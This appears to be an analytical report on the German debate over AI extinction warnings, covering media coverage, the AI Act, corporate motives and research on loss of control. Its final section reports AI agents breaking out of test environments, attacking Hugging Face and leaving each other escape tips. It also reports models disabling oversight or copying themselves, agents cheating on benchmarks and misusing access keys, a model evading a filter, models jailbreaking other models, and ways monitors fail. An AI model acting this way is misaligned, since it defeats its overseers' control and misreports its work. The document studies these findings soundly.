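Campaigners who fear extinction from AI may raise more public concern by talking about present harms such as unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups and so want to know which messages work.

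### What the newspapers covered

The most detailed German figures come from Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs*. They collected 2,217 articles on AI that nine leading news outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023, a period that includes both the pause letter and the extinction statement. About 600, or 27 per cent, raised a question of social justice, most often whether AI would replace workers. Most of these articles dealt with social justice only superficially.

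Brink and Grittmann examined the 600 articles more closely in *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz*. Discrimination by gender and race came up often, while other forms of inequality got little or no attention. The news therefore still covered present harms in the year of the warnings, but thinly and unevenly.

Business news, such as articles about new chatbots, is more likely than extinction warnings to draw attention away from present harms. Two thirds of the people and organisations that Grittmann and colleagues counted came from business, above all from AI companies. In *Risks and opportunities of 'generative A.I.'*, Meißner also found that business dominated 560 German online articles from November 2022 to April 2023. These articles mentioned opportunities more often than risks, and the most prominent risk was fake content. Kann complained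 that journalists seldom questioned the business decisions behind AI, according to *Studie zur Berichterstattung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a press release from the Otto Brenner Stiftung, the trade union foundation that published the larger study.

Some journalists responded to the warnings by writing about present harms. Grittmann and colleagues found articles that criticised dramatic long-term forecasts, especially those from AI companies, and then discussed the social problems AI already causes.

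*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted articles on existential risk separately, which Grittmann and colleagues did not do. It covered English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In Europe, 52.2 per cent of the articles that reported some harm from AI mentioned societal risks such as job losses and disinformation, 34.3 per cent mentioned legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and only 9.0 per cent mentioned existential risks, compared with 7.2 per cent worldwide. A language model sorted the articles with moderate accuracy, so small differences mean little, and English-language outlets are a poor guide to what German newspapers reported.

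In one comparison, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent) and environmental risks less often (0.7 against 2.4 per cent). This looks a little like existential risks drawing attention away from environmental ones, but right-leaning outlets probably write less about environmental damage whatever the subject.

Shares like these cannot settle the question. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI in a month, 30 of them about discrimination. The next month it prints 120, because it adds 20 about extinction and keeps the rest of its coverage the same. The share about discrimination falls from 30 to 25 per cent, although the number of articles about it hasn't changed. To find out whether the warnings displaced coverage of present harms, we would have to compare the number of articles on those harms before and after the warnings.

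Individual articles can still illustrate the critics' point. dpa's *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* ("What concrete dangers does AI pose?") describes mosquito-sized drones carrying nerve poison and an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories. It mentions disinformation, copyright, data protection and the labour market only in half a sentence at the end, as examples of what such scenarios distract from.

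### Whether the warnings weakened laws

The AI Act fits poorly with the critics' claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. In December 2023, about six months after the extinction statement and five weeks after the Bletchley summit, EU negotiators agreed on duties for models with systemic risk. In the same deal, they banned social scoring and most software that infers employees' emotions at work, and they kept strict duties for hiring software. After the summit, the German government had argued that the Act should regulate applications, where most present harms occur. If the summit had distracted it from those harms, we would expect it to have argued for strict rules on frontier models instead.

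Some protections against present harms did become weaker or fail, but for other reasons:

- Surveillance: the European Parliament had wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places. Governments secured exceptions for the police, for example to look for kidnapping victims or prevent a terrorist attack.
- Work: in October 2024 the German labour and interior ministries drafted a law on employees' data, which would have limited how employers monitor staff. It lapsed after the coalition collapsed the following month.
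- Liability: in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case in court. It said that it saw no prospect of an agreement.

The delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties fits the distraction claim better, because the German government supported the delay and also came to demand strict rules for developers. But the Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards were not ready and companies needed relief. Germany and France had asked for a one-year postponement in November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty. The delay became law in July 2026, so the extinction warnings of that September came too late to influence it.

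The delay can be explained without a hidden reason, although official reasons are not always the real ones. The companies that would have had to comply wanted the delay, and competitiveness had been the government's main concern since 2018. To make their case, the critics would need evidence, such as a memo or a witness, that officials accepted weaker rules on hiring software because extinction seemed more important, and no such evidence seems to be public.

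Critics could argue that even if the warnings distract no one from present harms, they might give politicians an excuse for lighter rules. In 2023 Privitera of KIRA argued for limiting strict rules to the strongest AI models. He was talking about duties for developers, but a politician who wanted lighter rules for everybody else could borrow the argument.

For most of the period, German officials also paid too little attention to extinction for it to displace much else. They hardly mentioned it until 2026.

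### Agendas, money and appointments

The critics have a good reply to the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple effect on individuals, but notes that the result leaves open whether warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A few dozen people decide what a summit discusses, who gets a grant and who sits on an expert panel. The warnings could influence them without changing the average citizen's opinion.

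The Bletchley summit is probably the clearest example of attention moving away from present harms, since the British hosts gave most of the programme to frontier risks. But the German delegation pushed for a focus on opportunities, so if it gave discrimination less priority, it did so because of hopes for economic and medical benefits.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the FDP, argues that funding from effective altruists has influenced research agendas, public debate and political decisions, and that panic about existential risk distracts from bias and data protection. It suggests that SB 1047, a Californian bill to prevent catastrophic harm from very large models, is the best example. But the governor vetoed that bill in September 2024 and signed more than a dozen other AI bills the same month, several of them against deepfakes, which are a present harm.

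The effect of funding is harder to assess. If Open Philanthropy had not funded alignment research, its donors might have spent the money on malaria rather than on research into discrimination. But grants can also draw researchers to a topic, and a doctoral student who takes one to study deceptive models will not spend those years studying unfair credit scores. There is little sign of this in Germany so far. The federal research ministry funded critics such as Rehak and the Karlsruhe team, and the government chose Krüger, who is not an alarmist, for the international safety report.

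DE-AISI, whose remit is still in dispute, could strengthen the critics' case. Some of its first staff come from BNetzA, which also has to enforce the AI Act. If those people would otherwise have prepared to supervise hiring software, and BNetzA has not replaced them, the institute is taking resources from work on a present harm.

### Remedies that serve both concerns

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, who signed the extinction statement while in Bonn, replied to a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He asked why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one such connection. It argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other existential risks worse, and AlgorithmWatch later made a similar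 argument about the erosion of democracy. On this view, work on present harms also helps prevent extinction.

The practical case for cooperation is that some remedies address both present harms and extinction risk. Incident reporting is perhaps the best example. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers a breach of fundamental rights as well as a death or the failure of critical infrastructure. An authority that receives such reports needs engineers who can reconstruct what a system did, and the same engineers could investigate a biased hiring program or an agent that escaped its test environment.

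Independent oversight similarly requires that outside testers have access to a model, whether they are looking for discrimination or for signs that it resists correction. Both sides of the German debate lost something when the Commission gave up the liability directive. The directive would have helped a rejected job applicant get evidence from a company, and might have helped a firm whose computers an AI agent had damaged.

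Other remedies address only one of the two concerns. Pausing the training of larger models does not help someone whom existing software has wrongly denied a benefit, and an audit for gender bias will not reveal whether a model hides its abilities from testers. The two concerns can also conflict. People who worry about the power of a few companies often want developers to publish their models so that anyone can use and study them, while people who worry about loss of control point out that nobody can recall a published model.

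Work on extinction risk and work on present harms compete less for money when they share remedies. If half of an authority's costs for one kind of work are for engineers and computers that the other also needs, adding the other raises its costs by only half. The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is most plausible where the two kinds of work share nothing.

### Evidence that would decide the matter for Germany

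A German version of the experiments should make participants choose between priorities, for example by asking them to divide 100 million euros among research on discrimination, surveillance, jobs and loss of control after some of them have read extinction warnings. Researchers could ask again a month later. Ideally, participants would include officials and the staff of members of parliament, since their priorities matter most here. If those who had read the warnings gave less to research on discrimination than the others did, the critics would have evidence that Hoes and Gilardi's separate ratings could not provide.

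To test whether extinction warnings draw German media attention away from present harms, somebody would have to count articles on each harm, week by week, around the pause letter, the extinction statement and the warnings of September 2026. If they do, there should be fewer articles on discrimination after each warning, and the drop should be larger than after an ordinary product launch.

Much of the evidence on policy already exists. The federal government publishes a database of the research projects it funds, and the Bundestag publishes which experts its committees invite. One could use these records to check whether grants for research on discrimination, surveillance and work shrank when grants for frontier risks grew, and whether AlgorithmWatch and the trade unions got fewer invitations. The government would also have to disclose how many of DE-AISI's staff came from teams preparing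 to enforce the AI Act, and whether anyone has taken over their old work.

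## Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of extinction in September 2026, many German journalists asked what the companies stood to gain. *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* (Stoppel, 2026) reported that critics suspected the warnings were calculated and had little to do with real worry. Two days later, *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen* (Lohner, 2026) called the warnings ideal advertising and added that it did not matter which risk was real.

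### How a warning could pay

Companies usually advertise their products as safe, but AI companies often warn that theirs are dangerous. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls this habit "doom trolling". Janzen reports in *Warum das Silicon Valley vor der eigenen Technologie warnt* that Newport thinks investors care less about a company's current revenue if they believe it is building the most powerful tool ever made. This would help companies that lose money, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Kevin Bauer of Goethe University Frankfurt told Thelen, in *KI-Riesen vor Börsengang*, that investors in such companies consider promises for the future as well as present results.

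Warnings could also benefit the companies by leading to regulation. Rules against a distant catastrophe do not restrict what a company sells today, and complicated rules are easier for large companies to follow. If a safety assessment cost 20 million euros, a company with 20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with 50 million would spend 40 per cent.

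But a warning can benefit a company even if the person giving it is sincere. To show that companies warn *because* it pays, we have to look at their conduct. If the motive were commercial, we would expect that:

- companies warn most when they are raising money;
- they resist duties for their present products and favour rules that burden rivals;
- they drop safety promises once these become expensive;
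- they do not give up revenue because of the danger;
- people with nothing to gain do not give the same warnings.

An observation helps us tell a frightened company from a calculating one only if the two would behave differently. Suppose we think the two are equally likely, and that 80 per cent of frightened companies would pause training after an accident but only 40 per cent of calculating ones would. Seeing a pause should then raise our estimate of the probability that the company is frightened from 50 to 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, but most of the real evidence is probably no stronger.

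The September warnings came weeks before Anthropic's flotation, which fits the suspicion that they serve the companies issuing them. But they also came weeks after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, which could explain the timing too.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman toured the world's capitals and called for global regulation of AI. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), based on European Commission files obtained for TIME magazine, reports that his company had privately sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act in September 2022. The paper argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk system", a class that brings duties such as transparency and human oversight. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. It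 also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption also gave OpenAI most of what it wanted. In his view, the company asked politicians to regulate it but refused when they proposed making its own safety measures the legal minimum.

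This fits the expectation that companies resist duties for their present products. But the paper was about GPT-3, and believing that GPT-3 is harmless is compatible with believing that its successors are dangerous. Microsoft and Google wanted much the same, so explaining the lobbying requires no special theory about extinction warnings. OpenAI also told TIME that it had supported a separate category for foundation models, which carried its own duties. The files show that OpenAI wanted fewer obligations, as nearly any company would. They are more useful as a lesson for officials, who should ask a company that calls for regulation which specific rules it would accept.

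### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a more flexible policy. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

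In a longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without help from other companies and states. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and promises a risk report every three to six months.

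Anthropic said that some models had clearly approached the thresholds. It therefore withdrew the promise at about the time keeping it might have become expensive, as a sceptic would predict. But a frightened company might have done the same, because pausing alone looks pointless, or even harmful, to anyone who thinks less careful rivals would take the lead. A company that only wanted to advertise its product as dangerous would also have had some reason to keep such an impressive promise. The episode is much better evidence that voluntary promises do not survive competition than that Anthropic's fears are false.

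Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the existential risk at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Cash.Online's *OpenAI-Börsengang verschoben* (2026). One would expect someone with that belief to devote a larger share to safety. Computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research needs people more than chips, and one week may not be typical. Still, the company could easily publish a better figure, such as the share of its staff and budget that goes to safety.

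### Pauses and a shelved model

Stopping work costs money while rivals carry on, so a pause is better evidence of real concern than a speech. OpenAI suspended some of its development and training after its agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI отложила выход на IPO из-за вопросов безопасности* (2026). It also introduced a rule that a model must be stopped unless staff establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about it is false. In late September it announced a wider pause. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month later OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests, which Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) also reported.

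All this counts against the crudest version of the suspicion, that the companies know the danger is invented. But it does not show that they fear extinction. A car manufacturer recalls cars with faulty brakes without thinking that cars threaten humanity, and a company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers has to worry about courts and regulators. A model that does not reliably follow its instructions is also hard to sell to a bank. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and outsiders cannot easily check how much work really stopped.

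Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's IPO is even weaker evidence. On 12 September he told Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of the work needed on safety. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) points out that OpenAI had raised 122 billion dollars in March and that its finance chief had already told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027. Business Today's *2026 public debut* adds that OpenAI had been considering a delay since June, when the markets were volatile. Safety may have been a real reason, but the delay would quite likely have happened without it.

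### Did danger sell Anthropic's shares?

Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO. Its draft prospectus, which reached journalists in September, had 80 of 261 pages on risks and 48 on its business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had given risks about 38 of 277 pages. The public version of Anthropic's prospectus in October had 93 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

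Some readers may take these pages as an admission of danger and others as advertising. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors can sue over a risk that a company concealed, so a cautious lawyer might list extinction even if the managers thought it very unlikely.

The prospectus partly advertises Anthropic's caution. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* quotes the company's expectation that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing suggests Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risk. Promoting caution is a more plausible commercial motive than doom trolling, since customers who fear AI may pay more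 for a supplier who seems careful.

Anthropic's flotation cannot show whether extinction warnings worked as advertising. The company had hoped for a valuation of about 2 trillion dollars, but by October estimates were down to 1.5 trillion, according to Kronen Zeitung's *Hohe Wachstumsraten*. Deutschlandfunk's *Erst Euphorie, dann Kursrutsch* reports that the shares opened about 35 per cent up in November and fell below the issue price within days. If the warnings were ideal advertising, investors who had heard so many of them should have been keener, but nervous markets and rising interest rates could also explain the disappointing price. Revenue growth of nearly 1,400 per cent in a year could equally explain why the company was worth so much in the first place.

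### Requests for regulation

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. It is therefore probably not trying to avoid all obligations, but it may be trying to choose them, since a single national law could replace stricter state laws. Kleine Zeitung's *Werbung statt Weltuntergang* does not rule out that Anthropic wants strict requirements to keep competitors away.

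Whether rules have that effect depends on how legislators write them. The start-up in the example above would pay nothing if the assessment applied only to models above a very high threshold of computing power, as the strictest model rules in the AI Act do. The burden would then fall on the companies asking for the rules and on their largest rivals, including Chinese ones. A company's position on such thresholds, and on liability for damage, would therefore be better evidence of its motives than a general call for regulation.

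A joint slowdown is open to the same suspicion. Kommersant reports that Altman is looking for a legal way to coordinate one, because an agreement with Google and Anthropic could look like collusion under US antitrust law. If three leading suppliers agree to compete less, their customers can't tell from the agreement whether its purpose is safety or profit.

Halm (2026), in *Die Bullshit-Apokalypse*, proposes another motive, that the heads of the AI companies have nothing to show and are bluffing their way out of their obligations. If those obligations were their spending commitments, we would expect them to use the alarm to get rid of some. But between May and October, Anthropic signed agreements to pay SpaceX's AI business up to 120.5 billion dollars for computing power. This counts against Halm's theory, although it is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's appeal for a slowdown.

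### Warnings from people with less to gain

Deutschlandfunk's *Doomsday-Szenarien mit Super-KI wirken wie Marketing-Strategie der Tech-Konzerne*, a commentary from September 2026, agrees that the scenarios suit companies about to go public, but concludes that they are not pure marketing, because independent researchers have been giving the same warnings for years. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio works at a university. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares had vested, NDTV reported, so his warning probably cost him a lot of money. Employees' signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are weaker evidence that the warnings are not marketing, since many who signed presumably still own shares.

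The commercial motive cannot explain why Hinton, Bengio and Coxon warn, but a warning can still bring attention, research grants or the feeling of doing something important. People with no financial interest can also be wrong. Those who resign are likely to be the most worried people in a company, so we cannot take their views as typical.

The Deutschlandfunk commentary also points out that most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies themselves, so an independent researcher may only be repeating what a company chose to publish. The July attack was an exception, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

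The security expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker considers the warnings justified in principle but says nobody can support the specific dates with evidence, according to t3n's *Panikmache oder echte Gefahr?* (2026). He has no obvious interest in Anthropic's share price, although his profession benefits when people worry about security.

### The interests of those who play the risk down

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Volker Wissing's party, the liberal FDP, wrote *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* about three years after ChatGPT came out. The essay has a section called "Follow the Money" about the donors Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto entrepreneur, and Dustin Moskovitz. All three had also invested in Anthropic by 2022. The essay does not mention this, although it would support its argument. But Moskovitz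 and Tallinn were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so their worry cannot have started with that investment.

The essay also describes how large AI companies suddenly argued against regulation in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. They said that a democratic country had to build AGI before China did. This counts against the view that fear of AI is the companies' best advertisement, because they evidently found fear of China more useful that year. But it does suggest that their views on regulation follow their interests.

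The foundation wants to know who pays for research on existential risk and who advises politicians. That is a fair demand, but it should apply to sceptics too. Aleph Alpha stood to gain from the joint paper with France and Italy, and Kersting disclosed his investment in the company. German companies that use AI want it soon and without much paperwork. The ministries had promised growth, and an official who accepted the warnings in 2024 would have had to explain why Germany still had no safety institute.

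We can also ask whether the German side's position changed when its interests did. The government opposed binding duties for developers while it had Aleph Alpha to protect, and demanded them after Aleph Alpha had largely given up building large models. This looks like self-interest, but the break-ins of summer 2026 explain the change equally well. The evidence about German motives is therefore as ambiguous as the evidence about American ones.

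Some of those who reassure the public about AI have a large financial interest in it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the laboratories' fears a "distraction", Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. But Huang also said that laboratories that cannot contain their experiments should be shut down, which would also hurt Nvidia's sales.

### What follows from a motive

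If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, as Lohner suggests, its warning is not evidence about the risk and should neither raise nor lower our estimate of it. Someone who thought the risk was 5 per cent, and who dismisses Amodei's essay as advertising, should still think it is 5 per cent. Likewise, a minister's reassurance gives us no reason to feel safer if the minister would have offered it in any case.

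*Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als ihr denkt*, an essay in the Berlin newspaper taz, compares the AI companies to people who build a leopard enclosure without a fence and then breathlessly warn everyone about the leopards. It argues that software which acts on its own is a defective product, and that the companies are trying to escape responsibility for it. They may well be, and that is a good reason to sue them and to check everything they say about their software. But we would have to examine the software itself to find out whether it is dangerous.

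## Is loss of control a real prospect?

Researchers in Germany have been examining the software since at least 2023, and they have found much more support for some steps of the argument than for others. They disagreed most openly at a press briefing on 25 August 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The transcript, Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), lists three panellists: Kristian Kersting from Darmstadt; Jonas Geiping, who leads a group on AI safety and efficiency at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen; and Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg.

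### What language models were not supposed to manage

At an earlier Science Media Center briefing, in December 2023, Kersting and three other researchers made claims about AI that we can now check.

| Claim in December 2023 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT can draw logical conclusions only to a very limited extent (Hoos) | true then, no longer true of the best models |
| Language models only reproduce what they have read (Liwicki) | very hard to maintain |
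| No single system can learn to bake a pizza and play the cello with a little practice (Kersting) | apparently still true |
| A super-AI would need too much energy (Liwicki) | open, since nobody knows how much it would need |
| AGI will not arrive in Kersting's lifetime | open |
| The scenario in which an AI kills everyone to cure lung cancer is unrealistic (Heesen) | open, since nothing like it has happened |

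The claims about what language models could not do have proved wrong or are being proved wrong. The claims about embodiment, distant dates and catastrophe have held up so far, partly because three years is too short a time to disprove most of them.

Marcus Liwicki thought that a model could learn mathematics if its training data contained enough mathematics exams, but that this was not intelligence. One way to test this is to give models problems that cannot have been in their training data. The American ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and games are much tidier than most real problems, but a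 system that only repeated its training data should have stayed near zero.

Systems can also now complete much longer tasks on their own. METR, an American non-profit, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, though it considers its tasks too short to measure anything above 16 hours reliably. The tasks are mostly software problems with a clear solution, and failing half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs.

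Geiping and colleagues in Tübingen, Stuttgart and Cambridge explained in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) why small improvements can have such large effects. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right can manage about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent it can manage about 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it complete a task ten times as long. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. But in the group's experiments, which gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

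The argument's claim about AI capabilities no longer depends on trusting what a company says about its own models, although none of this evidence shows that superintelligence is coming, since a trend can flatten.

### Hagendorff's burglar

Thilo Hagendorff in Stuttgart began testing in 2023 whether language models can deceive. In the simplest version, a model reads that it owns an expensive object in one room and a cheap one in another, and a burglar asks which room holds the expensive object. GPT-4 sent the burglar to the wrong room in 99.16 per cent of cases, Hagendorff reported in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. Earlier models lacked this ability. In a harder version, someone has warned the burglar to expect a lie, so the model can mislead him only by telling the truth. GPT-4 did so in 71.46 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step.

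Most people would also lie to a burglar, and the story gives the model a goal and only two possible answers. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could work out which statement would mislead somebody, but not that it was inclined to mislead its users. More worryingly, Hagendorff found that models sometimes deceived others needlessly when he put a text encouraging manipulative thinking before the tasks.

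Later experiments, on models newer than GPT-4, came closer to the behaviour that people who warn of existential risk have in mind. In December 2024 Apollo Research in London gave such models a goal and let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some tried to switch off the oversight, or to copy what they took to be their own software to another server. The situations were staged, and the models had strict instructions to pursue the goal.

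In 2025 Hagendorff, Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver used four reasoning models to persuade nine other models to answer harmful requests. The researchers instructed the attacking models once and did not intervene afterwards. They reported a success rate of 97.14 per cent, or 68 of 70 requests, so the figure seems to count a request as successful if any attacker succeeded with any target. A typical attempt would have had a lower chance of success. The attackers were following instructions, so the result is evidence about capability and weak safeguards, but it does not show that models have aims of their own.

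### Aims that nobody gave them

Krishna Gummadi, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, points out in Max Planck Forschung (2026) that a neural network by itself is not active. What it can do depends on the computing environment around it. On this view, people decide how much an AI system can act by connecting it to email, a browser or a bank account.

But people do not fully decide what the system then does. Geiping told the Science Media Center that over the past two years developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and gets a reward for solving them. This made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it also made some persist with a task when they should have stopped. Geiping cited records from the British AI Security Institute in which a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation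 and could go ahead, then noticed that the network looked like the real internet. It hesitated, but continued because it could still score points.

Kersting objected when Geiping spoke of the models' "motivation". He said the word implies self-interest and some kind of self-awareness, and that nobody knows whether these systems have either. Geiping replied that one could just as well speak of instrumental goals, meaning intermediate steps that help with a task, and that the choice of word did not matter much for what the system does.

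As with Rehak's argument about agency, the choice of word makes no difference to the company under attack. Kersting's objection is still useful because it raises the question of where the aim came from. In every recorded case, it seems to have come from a task set by people. The models took forbidden steps towards goals they had been given, which is Bengio's subgoal case on a small scale. No recorded case shows a model adopting a new final goal and keeping it across tasks.

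In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Ben Rank, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues at the ELLIS Institute and its partners saw the same pattern without looking for it. They gave AI agents ten hours and one powerful chip to train a small language model. The best agent averaged 23 per cent, against 51 per cent for the original developers' versions. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and presenting it as their own work. Some also found access keys for paid services and used them without permission. Nobody had told them to do so, and here too, everything they did served the assigned score.

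### Two readings of the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security holes in a supposedly isolated environment (Satter and Ersen 2026, *OpenAI-KI außer Kontrolle*). METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. watson's *KI gerät ausser Kontrolle* adds that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for months, some with tips for getting out of test environments. Anthropic then found three similar cases of its own, and Meta also reported incidents.

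The German government called the attack a "Paradigmenwechsel" (paradigm shift). Kersting thought the public was asking the wrong question. If a car in a crash test broke through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, everyone would ask about the safety precautions instead of marveling at how capable the car was. In his account, the developers had greatly reduced many safeguards, and Anthropic had even told its models to try to get out. He also disliked the term "break out" because it suggests that the system knows it is locked in.

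Geiping agreed that the test environments were too weak. He said that half a year earlier nobody had thought a model could get out of one, so OpenAI may have bought a cheaper environment than it should have. Models at that time could keep going for a few hours, while the new ones searched for weaknesses for days or weeks. He insisted that the incidents were related to the models' growing abilities.

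Lauscher took a position between them. She thinks the risk comes from what people do with a model's abilities, not from greater ability alone, for instance when they give a model internet access and thousands of tools, which nobody would have done with the first language models. She also noted that the companies gain publicity from their reports, and called for more independent tests.

Both readings can be true. The developers are responsible for a badly secured test, and the system was also stronger than they had expected. If poor security was the whole problem, better test environments should end the incidents, but if capability also matters, stronger models will find holes in those environments too.

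OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. This early test supports Geiping a little, but it is only one case, and Kersting could reply that the filter was poor.

The incidents did alarm one sceptic outside the universities, a taz columnist who had long thought that doomsday stories mainly raised the value of AI companies. In *Schlaue Agenten*, the columnist calls the attack frightening because the agents acted so independently. Johanna Pirker, who works at the technical universities of Munich and Graz, sees no catastrophic loss of control so far but says the problem is becoming visible, according to news.at's *KI-Kontrollverlust schreitet durch rasante Entwicklung rasch voran*. She also says that people with bad intentions are behind most attacks.

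### Whether people could still stop them

Geiping told the Science Media Center that losing control means, in practice, that a model copies itself to a server somewhere on the internet and nobody can get it back. He said this was still hypothetical in August and a question for the coming year. He also mentioned the simplest safeguard, testing dangerous systems on computers with no internet connection.

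That works for tests, but companies sell agents to be connected to other systems. Once connected, the agents need monitoring, which OpenAI had hardly been doing. Monitoring costs money, and Geiping's rough guess is that OpenAI runs perhaps millions of agents internally. Safeguards against misuse also hindered the defenders at Hugging Face, where staff analysed the attack with Chinese models, partly because many American models refuse to help with cyber defence.

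Geiping thinks better monitoring can solve the problems seen so far. Three lines of research suggest that it may get harder.

- Hagendorff fears that overseers will have no written reasoning left to read. In 2025 he and Sarah Fabi tested how well models already reason without writing, using 4,000 problems that a model had to solve before producing its first word. GPT-4.5 got 74.7 per cent right, although the researchers could not rule out that it used shortcuts. Geiping himself had helped to build a model with 3.5 billion parameters that does much of its reasoning in internal numerical states. Such designs can save computing power, so companies have a reason to adopt them.
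- Companies use AI models to check other AI models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel, Geiping and colleagues found that the mistakes of different models become more alike as the models improve. If two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If they make the same mistakes, the second monitor adds nothing.
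- Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and then behave differently. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien told news.at that this was a nightmare, and compared it to a medicine that acts differently in trials than in patients.

The alternative to watching a model is alignment, and the three panellists disagreed about how reliable it can be. Geiping described it as empirical. Developers show the model many examples of good behaviour and hope that it will act similarly in new situations, but they cannot write a rule into a neural network that it is certain to follow. Kersting partly disagreed. His group in Darmstadt combines neural networks with explicit rules, for example to filter unsafe images out of training data according to a written policy. It also tries to dampen particular activity inside a running model. Lauscher works on related methods and finds them effective but brittle.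 She mentioned the finding that a model trained to write insecure code can start making racist statements. She said alignment also tends to fail when requests are unlike anything in the training, such as those in less common languages.

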